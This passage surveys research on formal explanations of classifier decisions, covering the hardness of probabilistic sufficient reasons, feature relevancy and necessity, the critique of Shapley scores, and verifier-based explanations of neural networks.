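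The new formula has the same value as the old one if every variable equals its twin. Otherwise, an extra random feature decides whether to reverse the value, so exactly half of those cases come out true. If a choice of values makes the old formula true with probability p, the matching set makes the new formula true with probability

1/2 + (p − 1/2) / 2^k

which is above 1/2 exactly when p is. Further changes to the formula move the threshold from 1/2 to δ and stop the explanation from gaining anything by fixing other features.

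The oracle is needed because the difference from 1/2 can be extremely small. People who want explanations rarely care about such small differences, so Wäldchen and colleagues also studied a version with a probability gap γ. The answer must be yes if some set of at most k features is δ-sufficient, and no if none is even (δ − γ)-sufficient. Either answer is acceptable in between.

Sampling is then enough to check a set. With γ = 0.01, about 22,000 random completions give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, regardless of the number of features, and repeating the test makes it more reliable. BPP is the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve this reliably, so the gap lowers the complexity from NP^PP to NP^BPP, but choosing the set is still difficult.

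### Even a rough answer is hard to find

Finding an explanation that is only somewhat larger than necessary is also hard. Returning all d features gives a set at most d times too large. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set at most d^(1−α) times too large as networks grow, for any α above 0, even with a probability gap. This guarantee would still be weak, since for 1,000 features and α = 0.1 the factor is about 501, and an algorithm could return half of the features when one would be enough.

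The proof encodes a satisfiability problem in the network. For example, if the formula has 12 variables and δ is 0.9, the proof replaces each variable with seven new features and treats the variable as true only if all seven are 1. It then adds 900 padding features, and the network outputs 1 if the formula is true or all the padding features are 1. Every feature is 1 in the input to be explained.

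If some assignment makes the formula true, an explanation can fix the seven features of each variable that the assignment sets to true and leave the rest open. Each open group of seven features is all 1s with probability 1/128. There are at most 12 open groups, so the probability that any of them is all 1s is below 0.1. Fixing at most 84 features therefore keeps the decision with probability at least 0.9.

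If no assignment works, the output is 1 only when all the padding features are 1. Leaving one of them open lowers the probability to 1/2, so a 0.9-sufficient reason needs all 900. An algorithm accurate to within a factor of ten would report at most 840 features in the first case and at least 900 in the second, so it would solve the satisfiability problem. The probability gap doesn't make the problem easier, because the probabilities in the two cases are far apart.

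This example has 984 features, but anyone can solve a formula with 12 variables by trying all 4,096 assignments. The theorem therefore doesn't show that explaining a network with 1,000 features is infeasible.

### The rate-distortion heuristic

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a method the same group developed for real networks. The term "rate-distortion" comes from data compression, where a shorter description of a signal usually means a larger error in reconstructing it. Here the rate is the number of fixed features, and the distortion is half the expected squared change in the network's output when the other features are random.

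To avoid searching through sets, the method gives each feature a score s between 0 and 1. It replaces the feature's value x by s·x + (1 − s)·n, where n is random noise, so a score of 1 fixes the feature and a score of 0 leaves only noise. Gradient descent then adjusts all the scores together to minimize

distortion + λ × (sum of the scores)

where a larger λ gives a shorter explanation.

The distortion depends only on the mean and variance of the output. The method estimates these one layer at a time, treating the values that enter each layer as normally distributed. A ReLU unit's output is not normally distributed, so the method replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. A version that needs less computation also ignores correlations between units in the same layer. This would be wrong for h2 and h3 in the four-feature network, for example, because they can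 never both be 1 on 0/1 inputs.

On two image datasets, Macdonald and colleagues found that the method outperformed established ones, especially when only a few pixels could count as relevant. The method doesn't guarantee that its scores identify a smallest or nearly smallest set.

### Decision trees lose their advantage

On a decision tree, computing the probability and finding a minimal strict reason are both easy. But Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal δ-sufficient reason for every tree, input and δ. This confirmed a conjecture by Izza and colleagues. Finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason is hard for every fixed δ, but Arenas and colleagues left open whether finding a minimal one is hard for a fixed δ.

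The proof for minimal reasons uses the fact that fixing more features can lower the probability that an explanation holds. It starts from a formula made of clauses, with values assigned to some of its variables. Deciding whether some of those values can be withdrawn without lowering the expected number of true clauses is NP-hard, even if each clause has at most two conditions. Arenas and colleagues build a tree whose probability of output 1 is the expected share of true clauses. Withdrawing values then corresponds to removing features from an explanation.

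They also found two kinds of tree for which the problem is easier. In one, every subtree shares at most c features with the rest of the tree, for some fixed c. An algorithm can work up from the leaves, recording the best probability for each number of fixed features and each choice among the shared ones. It finds even a smallest δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time.

The other kind is monotone trees, for which minimal reasons are easy to compute. If the decision is 1, fixing a feature at 0 can never raise the probability that the decision stays 1, so the deletion procedure can free all such features first. After that, freeing another feature can never raise the probability, and the usual deletion argument works. For trees in general, Arenas and colleagues translated the search for a smallest reason into a SAT problem and reported that solvers can handle practical cases.

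Approximation doesn't rescue trees in general. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proved that, for every ε above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell these two cases apart for trees with n features:

- some set of at most n^ε features keeps the decision with probability at least 1 − ε;
- no set of fewer than n − n^ε features keeps it with probability even ε.

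For n = 1,000 and ε = 1/3, the choice is between a tree on which some set of ten features keeps the decision two-thirds of the time and a tree on which every set of fewer than 990 features keeps it less than a third of the time.

The result assumes that no algorithm solves SAT in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. Kozachinskiy can't simply encode a satisfiability problem in a tree, because finding an input with output 1 is easy for trees. His construction instead begins with a small tree that tests a randomly chosen clause, which creates only a slight difference in probability between the two cases. Combining many copies of this tree by a vote widens the difference, but it makes the final tree quasi-polynomially large, so the proof needs the stronger assumption.

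### Settling for local minimality

In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) require only that a δ-sufficient reason be locally minimal, meaning that removing any single feature would push the probability below δ. The three-feature example shows that such a set can still be much larger than necessary. But an algorithm can find one by repeatedly trying to remove single features, which takes polynomial time on decision trees and on compiled circuits that support fast counting.

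For naive Bayes classifiers, the method runs in pseudo-polynomial time, so it is fast when the numbers in the model are small. In experiments, Izza and colleagues found that locally minimal sets were usually minimal too. Harmful interactions between features may therefore be less common in ordinary models than in the hardness proofs.

### Linear models and a flexible threshold

For linear classifiers, choosing the features is easy, but computing the probability that they keep the decision is hard. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that if each open feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, no set of k features keeps the decision with higher probability than the k most important ones, so sorting features by importance still works. In one of their examples, the two most important of five features keep the decision with probability 7/8, and the next best pair does so with probability 5/8.

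It remains to find how many features are needed to reach δ, and a sample can't settle this if a set's true probability is almost exactly δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid such cases by drawing a new threshold at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, which is unlikely to fall very close to one of the relevant probabilities. Their algorithm then finds a smallest reason for the new threshold with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is now the permitted chance of failure. Apart from logarithmic factors, the time is proportional to

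d / (ε²γ²)

They argue that a refused loan applicant would hardly care whether her explanation holds for 95% of potential applicants or 94.9997%. A bank that must not overstate its guarantee can aim slightly above 95%, so that the random threshold never falls below 95%. Changing the threshold slightly doesn't help with decision trees in general, because Kozachinskiy's two cases are too far apart.

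### Explaining most inputs

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm that works for any model with 0/1 features and only needs to be able to run the model. The hardness theorems don't rule it out because its guarantee is weaker in two ways. It may fail on a small share of inputs, and it compares the length of an explanation with an average over all inputs instead of the smallest possible length for the input being explained.

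That average, C, is the mean size of the smallest strict sufficient reason. For the four-feature network, 14 of the 16 inputs need two features and the other two need three, so C is 34/16, or about 2.1. For most random inputs, the algorithm returns an explanation whose size is bounded by a polynomial in C and the reciprocals of the permitted error rates. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of features.

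The method relies on a theorem that if C is small, some shallow decision tree agrees with the model on most inputs. Such a tree may still be too large to build, but explaining one input requires only one path. The algorithm finds this path by repeatedly choosing the feature that, once fixed, makes the output most stable under random changes to the others. It then samples values for the features not on the path to check that fixing those on the path preserves the decision often enough.

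Blanc and colleagues point out that the greedy search in Anchors can return nearly all the features even when C is only 2. Their guarantee applies to inputs drawn uniformly at random, and most images drawn this way would look like noise. The guarantee is also weak if C is large, because the bound on the explanation's size is polynomial in C and may exceed the number of features.

### Linear functions in place of feature sets

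An explanation can also give weights to features instead of fixing them. Koriche and colleagues use linear functions with at most k nonzero weights that match the model's output exactly on the input being explained. For a loan with an interest rate of 8%, the function might assign −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history. A set of features would not show the size or direction of these effects.

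An explanation's relevance error is the expected difference between the model's output on x and its output on random inputs that the linear function treats like x. Minimizing this error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so the method minimizes the fidelity error instead. The fidelity error measures how far the linear function's output is from the model's on random inputs, and it can be estimated directly by sampling.

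The relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, where σ controls how closely the random inputs cluster around x. This factor is one over the probability that a random input agrees with x on all k features, so it is smaller when the inputs stay close to x. For five features, it is 32 when all inputs are equally likely (σ = 0) but only about 1.3 when σ = 3, where each feature has about a 5% chance of changing. The guarantee is therefore strong only for explanations of the model's behaviour near x.

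Koriche and colleagues minimize the sampled fidelity error in two ways. A mixed integer solver finds the best answer for the sample and can prove it is the best within seconds on small and medium datasets, but not on the largest. A much faster method improves the weights step by step, and at each step it keeps only k of them and restores the match with the model's output. In their tests, both methods had consistently lower relevance error than LIME, although LIME sometimes had lower fidelity error.

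## Relevant and necessary features, and the dispute over Shapley scores, from 2021

A decision can have too many minimal sufficient reasons to list, but people often need to know about only one feature. An auditor might ask whether an applicant's sex appears in any of the reasons for a refusal, and the applicant might ask whether her income appears in all of them.

A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. On the input 0011, the four-feature network has the minimal sufficient reasons {1,2} and {2,4}. Feature 2 is therefore necessary, features 1 and 4 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 3 is irrelevant. Because of hitting-set duality, the relevant features are also the ones that appear in contrastive explanations, which here are {2} and {1,4}.

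### Necessity takes one run per feature

A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can flip the decision. This follows from duality:

1. If changing feature i alone can flip the decision, {i} is a contrastive explanation. Every minimal sufficient reason shares a feature with it, and that feature can only be i.
2. If i belongs to every minimal sufficient reason, {i} shares a feature with all of them, and no smaller set does. So {i} is a contrastive explanation, and changing i alone can flip the decision.

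Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) restated the test in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. A feature is necessary if the other features together are not a sufficient reason. They concluded that necessity takes polynomial time to decide for models on which sufficiency is easy to check. These include decision trees and monotone models, but not neural networks.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) pointed out in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* that this particular check is easy for networks too, because it leaves only one feature open. If that feature is binary, there are two completions, and one of them is the input itself, so the test only has to run the network on the other. For 0011, the test runs the network on 1011, 0111, 0001 and 0010. Only 0111 gets output 1, so only feature 2 is necessary. Checking every pixel of a black-and-white image with 784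 pixels takes 784 runs and doesn't require a solver.

A feature with more values needs a run of the model for each value, which is impossible if the feature can be any real number. For models that only compare features with thresholds, one value from each interval between thresholds is enough. Capdevielle and Cifuentes find all the necessary features for a decision tree in time proportional to the size of the tree plus the number of features. Testing one value per interval doesn't work for ReLU networks, because they use the number itself in their weighted sums.

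Checking whether a feature is necessary takes little computation but is often uninformative. A decision has no necessary features if no change to a single feature can flip it, so the test is least informative for the most robust decisions. For example, when all inputs to the earlier network with 40 inputs in 20 pairs are 0, none of the 40 features is necessary, but all are relevant.

### Relevancy requires a search

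Huang and colleagues simplified the search for relevant features by showing that a feature is relevant exactly when some sufficient reason would stop being sufficient without it. The reason need not be minimal, because every minimal sufficient reason inside it must contain the feature. For example, feature 4 is relevant for the input 0011 because {2,3,4} is sufficient but {2,3} is not, since 1010 has the same values for features 2 and 3 but a different output. Testing a candidate set therefore takes two checks, rather than one check for each feature in the set. For a network, deciding relevance still requires choosing a set and checking all completions, which puts the problem in Σ2p.

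Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved in 2021 that relevancy can be decided in polynomial time on a decision tree. The seven-node diagram of the four-feature network is also a tree, with three paths to output 1. The input 0011 differs from the first path on feature 2, from the second on features 1 and 2, and from the third on features 1 and 4. The set {1,2} isn't minimal because it contains {2}. The remaining sets are {2} and {1,4}, so features 1, 2 and 4 are relevant. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extended the method to trees with numerical features. They also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether several given features occur together in one minimal sufficient reason, even on a tree.

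For monotone models, finding a minimal sufficient reason is easy, but Huang and colleagues proved that relevancy is NP-hard. Their proof encodes a satisfiability problem. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)". Replace "not a" with a new feature a′ and "not b" with b′, and add a feature t. The model outputs 1 if at least one of these conditions holds:

- a and a′ are both 1;
- b and b′ are both 1;
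- t is 1, at least one of a and b is 1, and at least one of a′ and b′ is 1.

The model is monotone, because raising a feature from 0 to 1 never turns the output off. When every feature is 1, {a,a′} and {b,b′} are minimal sufficient reasons. A minimal reason that contains t cannot contain either pair, because the pair would already be sufficient without t. It can therefore fix at most one of a and a′, and at most one of b and b′. This amounts to choosing true or false for the variables, and the set is sufficient only if the choice makes the formula true. The set {t,a,b′} works, since the formula is true when a is true and b is false. In general, t is relevant exactly when the formula can be true.

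Relevance can be hard to decide for linear classifiers for a similar reason. The earlier lender gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for a home, 2 for a clean payment record and 1 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 5. For an approved applicant with all four, savings are relevant exactly when some selection of the other features adds up to 4, one point short of approval. The job alone adds up to 4, so savings are relevant. With large weights, deciding whether some selection has an exact total is NP-complete, so relevance is harder to decide for linear classifiers than for decision trees. With small whole-number weights, an algorithm can keep track of the possible totals and answer quickly.

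| Model | Is this feature relevant? |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | P |
| Ordered decision diagram | in NP; hardness open |
| Free decision diagram | NP-complete |
| Deterministic decomposable circuit | NP-complete |
| Linear classifier with large weights | NP-complete |
| Monotone model | NP-complete |
| Decision list, random forest or neural network | Σ2p-complete |

For the last row, Huang and colleagues proved only that the problem is in Σ2p, and left the hardness proofs to future work. Hardness follows from the 2021 paper, which showed that relevancy is Σ2p-hard for formulas made of alternatives joined by "or". Such a formula is already a decision list, and the constructions described earlier turn it into a forest or a network of similar size. Relevancy depends only on the function, so the problem is Σ2p-hard for these models too. Capdevielle and Cifuentes list ordered decision diagrams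 as an open case.

### How the algorithms performed

Huang and colleagues tested two algorithms. The first works on compiled circuits. It gives a SAT solver two copies of the circuit, one to ensure that a set containing the target feature is sufficient and the other to ensure that the set isn't sufficient without that feature. They ran it on 11 sentential decision diagrams with 183 to 513 features and up to 9,472 nodes, with questions on 100 random inputs for each diagram. The average time per question was at most 23 seconds for any diagram, although one question took almost 16 minutes.

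The second algorithm works on any monotone model by guessing sets of features and using each failed guess to restrict the next. For the lender, it might first guess {savings}, which isn't sufficient, so the next guess must include at least one other feature. If it then guesses {savings, job}, the set has 5 points, which is sufficient, but would have only 4 without savings, which isn't, so savings are relevant. If a set would still be sufficient without the target feature, the next guess must leave out at least one of the set's other features. On five datasets, using a kind of neural network built to be monotone, the average time was between 1.4 and 8.3 seconds, and running the network accounted for at least 97% of that time. The slowest question took 40 seconds. The task would be much harder on an ordinary network, because checking a set would require a verification query instead of two runs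 of the network.

In the circuit experiment, between 85% and 100% of the features tested on each diagram were relevant. Testing for relevance therefore ruled out few features, and it doesn't rank the rest.

### Scores that disagree with relevance

Shapley scores rank features, but the ranking can conflict with relevance. For the input 0011, feature 3 is irrelevant but has a score of 1/12, while feature 4 is relevant but has a score of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva chose this function to illustrate the conflict, and argue that such conflicts make Shapley scores unsuitable as a measure of importance.

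Huang and Marques-Silva first argued against Shapley scores in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by checking all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features on all 16 inputs. The table gives the percentage of functions with at least one mismatch of each kind, and the number of cases among all 1,048,576 decisions.

| Mismatch | Functions affected | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
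| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score and a relevant one has a score of zero | 3.96% | 5,728 |

The percentages of functions make the mismatches look more common than they are, because a function counts if even one of its 16 decisions has a mismatch. The last kind of mismatch, which the worked example illustrates, affects at most one decision in 183.

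In a fifth kind, a special case of the second, an irrelevant feature has the largest score. For example, let the output be 1 when x4 is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. For the input 1111, the decision is 0 and the only minimal sufficient reason is {1,2,3}. Yet feature 4 has a score of 11/64, or about 0.17, while each of the others has about −0.12. Fixing x4 at 1 raises the average output considerably because it removes the cases where x4 is 0, which all have output 0.

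### Building a mismatch of any size

Four-feature functions might be unusual, so Huang and Marques-Silva proved that all five kinds of mismatch also occur with more features. One of their constructions takes any function that isn't constant and makes two copies of it, A and B, with separate features. It then adds two features, a mode and a switch:

- if the mode is 0, the output is 1 only when A and B are both 1;
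- if the mode is 1 and the switch is 0, the output is that of A;
- if the mode is 1 and the switch is 1, the output is that of B.

In the four-feature network, A is x1, B is x2, the mode is x3 and the switch is x4. The input being explained sets the mode and the switch to 1 and gives both copies the same values, chosen so that both output 0.

The switch is relevant because fixing it together with all of B's features guarantees output 0, but if only the switch is freed, A could determine the output and make it 1. The switch's Shapley score is zero because of symmetry. Fixing the switch replaces a mixture of A and B with B alone. If this raises the average output after some set of features is fixed, it lowers the average by the same amount after the matching set, in which A's and B's features are swapped. Both sets have the same size and therefore the same weight, so the effects cancel.

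The mode is irrelevant. If a set guarantees output 0 when the mode is 1, it also guarantees output 0 when the mode is 0, because output 1 then requires both copies to be 1. But fixing the mode at 1 makes output 1 easier to reach, which raises the average output, so the mode's Shapley score is positive.

This construction always gives an even number of features. Adding a feature that the function ignores makes the number odd without changing the other features' scores or which features are relevant.

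The theorem shows that such functions exist, but not that they are common. For ten features, this construction gives at least 65,534 of them, out of about 1.8 × 10^308 functions in total. Huang and Marques-Silva call their lower bounds loose and leave the distribution of these functions to future research.

Feature 4's score of exactly zero in the example also depends on x1 and x2 being equally likely to be 1. Otherwise, its effects don't cancel and the score isn't zero.

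Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect mismatches between Shapley scores and relevancy. On deterministic decomposable circuits, exact Shapley scores take polynomial time to compute, but deciding relevancy is NP-complete. If a feature's score were nonzero exactly when the feature is relevant, computing the scores would decide relevancy in polynomial time. So unless P equals NP, the scores must misidentify which features are relevant on some circuits.

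### Mismatches in trained models

Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six datasets, each with six to ten 0/1 features, and examined every possible input. The next table gives the percentage of inputs on which at least one irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one, again ignoring signs.

| Dataset | Features | Inputs with a misordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| mux6 | 6 | 59.4% |
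| 3of9 | 9 | 56.6% |
| xd6 | 9 | 56.3% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 32.3% |
| corral | 6 | 25.0% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 3.1% |

No relevant feature had a score of exactly zero in any of the six trees. But misordered features were common and sometimes reached the top of the ranking. On the xd6 data, irrelevant features made up most of the top three for 25.8% of the inputs.

These datasets are artificial benchmarks for learning logical functions, and the percentages weight every input equally. The results are evidence that training doesn't remove the problem, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it affects a large network or a bank's real applicants.

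The SHAP tool also introduces approximation error. On the same six trees, its feature ranking matched the exact ranking for only 3.5% of inputs.

### Average influence and guaranteed decisions

Shapley's formula measures a feature's effect on the average output, so none of these mismatches is an error in the formula. The average output rises from 3/8 over all inputs to 1/2 over those with x3 at 1, so a positive score for feature 3 is reasonable. Relevance is an all-or-nothing property that depends on which sets of features guarantee a decision. A feature can shift the average without being part of any guarantee, and a relevant feature's effects on the average can cancel out.

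Huang and Marques-Silva object to the claim, made in earlier work on Shapley scores, that any feature with no influence on the prediction scores zero. Shapley's formula guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature "useful" if changing it alone flips the decision on at least one input. Feature 3 is useful because changing it turns 1000 into 1010 and the output from 0 to 1. The claim is therefore wrong if "influence" means a role in the reasons for this particular decision, but not if it refers to the model's behaviour over all inputs.

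The critics' argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Huang and Marques-Silva say no one has proved that Shapley scores capture any specific property of explanations. The scores come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to a few axioms. Dividing a payoff fairly doesn't by itself show that the scores help someone understand a decision.

The critique had a mixed reception. In 2023, NeurIPS rejected Huang and Marques-Silva's paper with the general constructions, and the two researchers encourage people to read the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), which presents the argument using a decision tree.

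### Mistakes from trusting either measure

Suppose the input 0011 represents a refused applicant who cannot change feature 2. She can be approved only by changing features 1 and 4 and keeping feature 3 at 1. If she relies on Shapley scores, she has no reason to change feature 4, whose score is zero. She would still be refused if she changed only feature 1, giving 1011, or only features 1 and 3, giving 1001.

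If feature 4 were the applicant's sex, an auditor could similarly mistake its score of zero for evidence that the model didn't use sex in this decision. But {2,4} is a minimal reason for the refusal, and applicants 1010 and 1011, who differ only in feature 4, get different decisions.

Relevance can mislead the same applicant. If she is told that feature 3 is irrelevant, she might let it change to 0 while she changes features 1 and 4. The result is 1000, which the network also refuses. A contrastive explanation works only if all the other features, including irrelevant ones, stay fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva are right that she never needs to change feature 3 to flip this decision, but she may need to keep it fixed.

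Someone forecasting approvals would also be wrong to ignore feature 3. If all inputs are equally likely, the network approves half the applicants with x3 at 1 and a quarter of those with x3 at 0. Shapley scores are better suited than relevance to questions about averages, but relevance is better for checking whether a feature can be part of the reason for a decision. Even for averages, a single Shapley score summarizes many of them and can hide effects that cancel.

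### Changing what the score measures

Huang and Marques-Silva first suggested ranking features by how often they appear in minimal sufficient reasons, with more weight on shorter ones. For 0011, feature 2 would come first, features 1 and 4 would tie, and feature 3 would get zero. But there can be exponentially many reasons. Capdevielle and Cifuentes proved that counting the minimal sufficient reasons that contain a given feature is #P-complete, even for decision trees.

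In 2024 and 2025, Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed keeping Shapley's formula but replacing its value function, the average output φ(S). Not every replacement helps. When the output is 0 or 1, using the probability that the decision stays the same only reverses the signs of the scores if the decision is 0, and changes nothing if it is 1. So feature 3 would still have a nonzero score and feature 4 a score of zero.

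One value function that removes the mismatches gives a set of features the value 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 if it isn't. A feature's score is then the share of all orders in which fixing it completes a sufficient reason. For 0011, a set is a sufficient reason if it contains feature 2 and at least one of features 1 and 4, so only the order of these three features matters. Feature 2 completes a sufficient reason in four of their six orders, and features 1 and 4 do so in one each.

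| Feature | Status | Score from average output | Score from sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | relevant | −1/8 | 1/6 |
| 2 | necessary | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | irrelevant | 1/12 | 0 |
| 4 | relevant | 0 | 1/6 |

The new scores are zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones. Fixing more features never makes a sufficient reason insufficient, so fixing a feature never has a negative effect that could cancel a positive one. A feature therefore has a positive score if it completes a sufficient reason in at least one order of fixing features, which is the same as being relevant.

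This guarantee also makes the scores hard to compute. Deciding whether a score is above zero is equivalent to deciding relevancy, which is Σ2p-complete for networks and NP-complete for deterministic decomposable circuits. Huang and Marques-Silva had already pointed out in 2023 that any score that respects relevancy would be hard to compute for such circuits.

Sampling can still estimate the new scores when a solver can answer verification queries. For each random order of 784 pixels, a binary search takes about ten queries to find where the fixed pixels first become sufficient. Estimating one pixel's score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 orders, or 184,000 queries. At 0.07 seconds per query, the speed in the 2018 experiments, that is about three and a half hours. As with the original scores, an error of 0.01 is too large to tell most relevant pixels from irrelevant ones.

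The new scores also lose information that the old ones contain. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature pushes the output up or down. They also don't reflect how close a set of features comes to guaranteeing the decision. Fixing feature 2 alone keeps the decision on 0011 with probability 7/8, but the new value function gives {2} the same value as the empty set.

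## Explaining networks with verification engines, from 2023

In the 2018 experiments, a solver took about a minute to find a minimal sufficient reason for one digit image, and the free pixels could take any value. Dedicated verification engines usually solve a narrower problem. They check whether the decision can change if each free feature moves by at most ε from its current value. Researchers built these engines because of adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input, often invisible to people, that make a network misclassify it. From 2023, several groups used the engines to compute explanations.

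### How a verifier answers the question

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the method behind most modern verifiers, which is called branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample with a fast attack. If the attack succeeds, the decision can change.
2. Otherwise, compute a bound on how close any input in the region can come to a different decision. If the bound falls short, the decision cannot change.
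3. If neither step gives an answer, pick a ReLU unit that could be either on or off, and repeat the steps for each case separately.

If the input to the four-feature network is 0011, the features can take any real value, feature 2 is held at 0 and ε is 0.45, then x1 is at most 0.45, and x3 and x4 lie between 0.55 and 1.45. The worst case is 0 for h1, 0.9 for h2 and 0.35 for h3. These add up to 1.25, which is above the threshold of 1, so the bound is inconclusive. But no single input reaches this total, because h2 reaches its worst case when x4 is high and h3 when x4 is low.

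The verifier can therefore split on h3. If h3 is off, the total is at most 0.9. If h3 is on, x4 can be at most x1 + x3 − 1, which is at most 0.9. That limits h2 to 0.35 and the total to 0.7. The total stays below 1 in both cases, so {2} is sufficient within 0.45.

Each split can double the number of cases, but a small neighbourhood leaves few units to split. With ε at 0.1 and all four features free, h1 and h3 are always off and h2 is at most 0.3, so the first bound is enough. Explanations of image networks are feasible to compute for the same reason, because many units stay on or stay off throughout the region when pixels can change only slightly. The worst case is no easier, since finding a smallest sufficient reason remains Σ2p-complete.

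### What the neighbourhood gives up

Within ε = 0.45 of the input 0011, {3} and {4} are also sufficient reasons for the decision. When features can only be 0 or 1, feature 3 belongs to no minimal sufficient reason, and {2} is not sufficient because the input 1010, which lies outside the neighbourhood, gets a different decision. If ε is below 1/3, the empty set is sufficient, so no feature has to be fixed to keep the decision the same.

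An ε-bounded explanation therefore identifies features that protect a decision against small changes, but it doesn't show what makes an image a 7. In the digit experiments below, ε is usually 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover erasing a stroke or even noticeably fading it. A larger ε can also make the explanation larger, because a larger neighbourhood can contain more counterexamples.

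Huang and Marques-Silva studied the connection between robustness and explanations in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023). A set of features is sufficient within ε exactly when no adversarial example within ε leaves all of those features unchanged. Any tool that can find or rule out adversarial examples can therefore be used to run the deletion procedure. Hitting-set duality also holds, because its proof only restores changed features to their original values, which never moves an input out of the neighbourhood.

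### Bounding the smallest explanation

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, kept the stricter definition, in which free pixels can take any value, and looked for minimal sufficient reasons that were provably close to the smallest. Their program runs two searches in parallel. One uses the deletion procedure, starting with the pixels that LIME ranks as least important. The size of its current set is an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient reason.

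The other search computes a lower bound. It first counts the necessary features, each of which can flip the decision alone. It then finds pairs of features that can flip the decision together, and computes the fewest features that include at least one from each pair. The lower bound is the sum of these two numbers, which is two for 0011 with 0/1 features. If the upper and lower bounds were seven and five, the explanation would be at most 1.4 times the smallest possible size.

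Bassan and Katz tested networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units on images of digits and clothing, with a time limit of one hour per image. On average, the final upper bound was 1.61 times the lower bound for digits and 1.19 times for clothing. The lower bound rose quickly at first and then more slowly, since an image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels to check. When they treated groups of neighbouring pixels as single features, no run reached the time limit, but the explanations contained more pixels because fixing a group fixes every pixel in it.

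### Choosing the order of the pixels

Wu, Wu and Barrett's VeriX (2023) runs the deletion procedure within ε. It starts with the pixels to which the network is least sensitive, because these are most likely to be removable. Its successor, VeriX+ (2024), ranks pixels using the verifier's bounds and tries to free many at once. If the decision holds with half of the pixels free, a single query removes that half. Otherwise, the program halves the group and tries again.

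Testing pixels in batches saves queries only for pixels that can be removed. Each kept pixel needs its own counterexample to prove that it is necessary, so an explanation with 280 pixels takes at least 280 successful searches. De Palma and colleagues found that batches rarely helped once a single pixel had failed the test, so their program, FaVeX, switches to testing pixels one by one after the first failure.

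Larger images remain difficult. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) resized digit images from 10×10 to 50×50 pixels and found that VeriX's running time rose steeply, even on a network with just two hidden layers of 50 units.

### Explaining a sequence of actions

A network that steers a robot makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the next input. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) looked for sets of inputs across several steps that guarantee the whole sequence of actions. The direct approach joins one copy of the network per step into a single large network, which makes every query harder.

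The faster method starts with all inputs fixed at every step and removes inputs from the first step, then the second, and so on. While it works on one step, all later inputs are still fixed, so if any action changes, the one at that step must change first. Each query then needs only one copy of the network and the rules linking one step to the next.

On a simulated grid with eight inputs per step and up to 14 steps, this method took one second on average, compared with 304 seconds for the joined network. A different method, used to find smallest explanations, collected contrastive explanations by working backwards from each step. It solved 99.7% of cases, compared with 29.8% for the joined network. In one example, five of the 64 sensor readings guaranteed all eight moves.

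### Explaining a simplified network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan and colleagues, 2025) speeds up each query by replacing the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. Any set of features that guarantees the decision on the smaller network also guarantees it on the original. The converse can fail, so the first explanation may include unnecessary features. The method then gradually restores detail to the network and tries to remove more features.

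For 0011 and ε = 0.45, a simple version removes h3 from the four-feature network and adds h3's largest possible value, 0.35, to the total. The deletion procedure, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then returns {3,4}, because freeing feature 3 along with 1 and 2 would allow a total of 1.25. With h3 restored, the procedure can drop feature 3 and return {4}.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses simplified bounds to free many features in one step. It computes the most that each feature could add to the score of each competing class. It can free a whole group if, for every competing class, the sum of these amounts stays within the current class's lead. Testing features separately and then freeing all that pass would be wrong, because two features can flip a decision together even when neither can alone.

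For example, suppose the predicted class leads class A by 10 points and class B by 20. Freeing each of three features could add at most 2, 7 and 3 points to A, and 8, 4 and 3 to B. FAME frees the third feature first, because it could use up at most 30% of either lead, compared with 40% for the first and 70% for the second. It then frees the first. The second stays fixed, because freeing all three could add 12 points to A, which is more than the 10-point lead.

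These bounds are loose when every feature can vary. FAME therefore starts by assuming that only a limited number of features change, frees a group of them, and recomputes the bounds. An optional final stage uses VeriX+ to remove any remaining unnecessary features.

### Measurements

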